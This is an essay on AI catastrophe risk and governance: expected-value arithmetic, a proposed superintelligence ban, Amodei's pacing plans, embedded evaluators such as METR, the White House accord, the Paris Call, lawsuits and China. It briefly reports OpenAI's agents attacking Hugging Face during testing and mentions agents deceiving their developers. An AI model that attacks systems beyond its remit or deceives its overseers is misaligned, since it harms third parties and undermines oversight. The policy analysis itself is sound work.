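Suppose a program of compulsory inspections costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%. It would save an expected 1.64 million lives, at about $610,000 each. American regulators often accept costs of around $10 million to prevent one death, so the program looks like a bargain. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

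| Risk without inspections | Effect of inspections on the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cut by a tenth | 8.2 million | $122,000 |
| 2% | Cut by a tenth | 1.64 million | $610,000 |
| 0.1% | Cut by a tenth | 82,000 | $12.2 million |
| 2% | Cut by a thousandth | 16,400 | $61 million |
| 2% | Raised by a tenth | −1.64 million | – |

People who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 10% can still support the same program. It therefore matters little whether we use the median or the mean from the AI Impacts survey, which differ by less than a factor of two. A person who thinks the risk is one in a thousand would narrowly reject the program.

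The figures in the second column are much less certain than those in the first, because no survey has established how far inspections would reduce the risk. Inspections might do almost nothing, or even raise the risk if they slowed careful companies and let a reckless one take the lead. A campaigner who quotes only the probability of doom leaves out the effect of inspections, which is the number that matters most to the decision.

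Bostrom's point about the harm of delay applies here too. The 1.64 million lives equal about ten days of deaths worldwide, so a ten-day delay to an AI that was certain to end death from disease and old age would cancel the whole benefit. Few people are certain of that, but even if the chance of such an AI were one in a hundred, a delay of about 1,000 days would cancel it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

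The forecasts also depend on policy. Some panel members doubted that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to force governments to act. If a government cited their low forecasts as a reason to do nothing, one of the reasons for those forecasts would no longer hold.

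## What each side wants done

Companies will train their next models before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is, so people on every side are already proposing what to do. The proposals differ in how much AI development they would stop, who would have to comply, and whether outsiders could catch a company that broke the rules.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin (2026), in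 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development. That would include people who want only modest rules or have no opinion, so the 64% is the better figure.

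Stuart Russell, who signed, says this isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. For now it would work much like a ban, because researchers' estimates of the risk are so far apart that a consensus could take decades. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

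The call doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban. Its definition of superintelligence depends on what a system can do, which developers can't measure until they have trained it. Inspectors would need a limit on something they can check beforehand, such as the number of chips in a training run, and large data centers are hard to hide. But as training methods improve, developers need fewer chips for the same result. The limit would have to keep falling, or governments would have to police research, which is much harder than counting chips.

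### Slowing down together

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

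The signatories agree on little beyond that, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the arrangements themselves before the government steps in. Altman didn't sign, though he told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

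Amodei did sign, and in September he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access to examine how it trains its models and to report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can break into software at a certain rate, which would have to pass alignment tests before the company developed it further. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

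Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman supported the plan and committed OpenAI to its first step, admitting evaluators. The evaluators could also check whether companies keep to the limits agreed in the second step, but there is no comparable way to check the third. Amodei says only that governments should take the difficulty of verification seriously.

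In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed putting much of this into law. The law would apply only to frontier companies and would let regulators block a release or even a training run, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company that finished a much more capable model could not use it to develop the next ones for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Amodei would also stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

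Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost absurdly short. In his optimistic case, there are six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the extra year or two that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The law's waits of 60 to 90 days might come close, adding up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

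### What the companies have done

Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Prothom Alo reports that the company removed the pledge from its safety charter in 2026, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. That argument may be right, but a pledge gives outsiders little assurance if the company can withdraw it when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage.

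Both leading companies have since slowed down briefly. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI also paused work on its next-generation Astra model. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Anthropic's delay is a better example of pacing because Amodei says no incident prompted it, while OpenAI stopped because of an attack. He calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

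Companies have made more progress with outside evaluators. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. A second group, SecureBio, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

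Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes all this but thinks the companies haven't delivered the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

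Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A regulator could avoid the worst of this conflict of interest by charging every frontier company a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

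### Accountability and resilience

Equity critics want rules for systems that people already use. Müller and Spielkamp describe how AlgorithmWatch develops methods for "fundamental rights impact assessments", which examine how a system could violate people's rights. The organisation also investigates systems from outside. It found, for instance, that safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland didn't properly recognise regional candidates. Researchers can run checks like this by asking a chatbot questions, without working inside the company.

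The AI Now Institute and two other groups made a broader proposal in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023). They want governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, set clear prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems aren't harmful. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also put the burden of proof on developers, but they worry about a different harm.

Accountability may come too late for a sudden catastrophe. Lawsuits make a company pay after it has done damage. A firm valued at $2 trillion could perhaps cover a botnet that cost hundreds of billions, but no firm could pay for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and the courts might not survive to order payment. An impact assessment comes earlier, but usually when an organisation is about to use a system, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had them. The licensing regime that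 Russell wants, like those for aviation and medicine, could apply from the start of training.

Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, which demands the most work from governments, hospitals and software makers. A health ministry could check its progress by hiring people to attack a hospital's network and timing how long the staff take to restore service. It could do this without China's agreement or access to anyone's trade secrets. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption suggests that institutions which take decades to reorganise around a new technology may take just as long to defend themselves against it.

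Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

The table compares what each proposal would require.

| Proposal | What it requires | Who must act | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No superintelligence until both conditions are met | All developers | Not specified; perhaps by tracking chips |
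| July petition | Tools for a coordinated slowdown | The US government, with others | Nothing to check until the tools exist |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Frontier companies | Published findings and disputes over redactions |
| Coordination among democracies | Common standards and limits on speed | Companies and governments | Embedded evaluators |
| Global coordination | An agreement that includes China | Governments | Unsolved |
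| Accountability | Proof of safety, rights assessments and liability | Companies and organisations that use AI | Regulators, courts and outside investigators |
| Resilience | Stronger defences across society | Governments, hospitals and software makers | Drills and security tests |

### Official moves and who was present

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

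State legislators from New York, Illinois and California had asked for something stricter that month. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The legislators didn't intend the agreement to replace regulation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

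The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a slowdown, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

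Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN gives a seat to countries that no company or summit has consulted. But Guterres can't compel member states to act, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes starting instead with a General Assembly process on verification and giving a central role to the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks.

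On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* says the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings. A victory wouldn't bind a developer in China. The suit could also make executives less open about the dangers of AI, because lawyers will advise them to say less if their warnings can be used as evidence against their company.

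### Would a slowdown help China?

Trump has said he doesn't want restrictions that make America "come in second to China". The strength of this objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If American companies were six months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of their lead. A two-year halt would use up all of it unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

Chinese companies might slow down to some extent anyway. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would slow them too, since they would have less capable American models to draw on. That is a good reason not to fear a short delay, but over several years they could learn to do without American models. Small safety requirements matter much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that outside audits and a way to verify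 where chips are would add a burden of perhaps 1%.

Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting the chips China can buy, but he also wants its cooperation, and these aims conflict. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House has at least taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less of either side than a slowdown.

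### Cartels and cheating

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Amodei's second step might need an exemption, because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could rule a pacing agreement illegal without considering its effects on safety. In a 1978 case the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

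A law that set the pace would avoid this problem, since companies that obey a regulator aren't conspiring. It could still protect rich, established firms, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers that objection, but a challenger would face the full rules just as it began to threaten Anthropic. Under a complete ban on superintelligence, by contrast, the leading companies would have the most to lose.

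Cheating would be easiest where a rule depends on intentions. Evaluators could check a company's records to see whether it used a new model during the waiting period. They would have more trouble judging the exception for safety work, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable. Mowshowitz fears that companies could fill mandatory risk reports with harmless material. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping another that it takes more seriously.

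These are reasons to expect some cheating, but not to give up on verification. A large secret training run would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. The third step is much weaker on verification, because no outside evaluator works inside a Chinese company on similar terms.

### Where the camps could work together

Outside access and incident reporting have the widest support. Amodei and Altman accept embedded evaluators, Karpf wants the government to require them, and Kerche and colleagues want independent audits of bias. Kapoor and Narayanan count on early, visible incidents to prompt a response, so they need companies to disclose those incidents. The Paris Call and the hotline with China also involve sharing warnings.

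But these people would look for different things once inside. METR wants to know whether an agent has deceived its developers. A community in Chile may want to know how much water a data center uses, and a data labeller in Nairobi may care most about contract terms. A single inspection law could cover all three, but Anthropic's current arrangement with METR mainly covers risks from Anthropic's models.

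The camps disagree most sharply about whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. If he would, he and the people who signed the call for a ban disagree mainly about whether such a pause is possible; otherwise, they would still disagree even with perfect verification.
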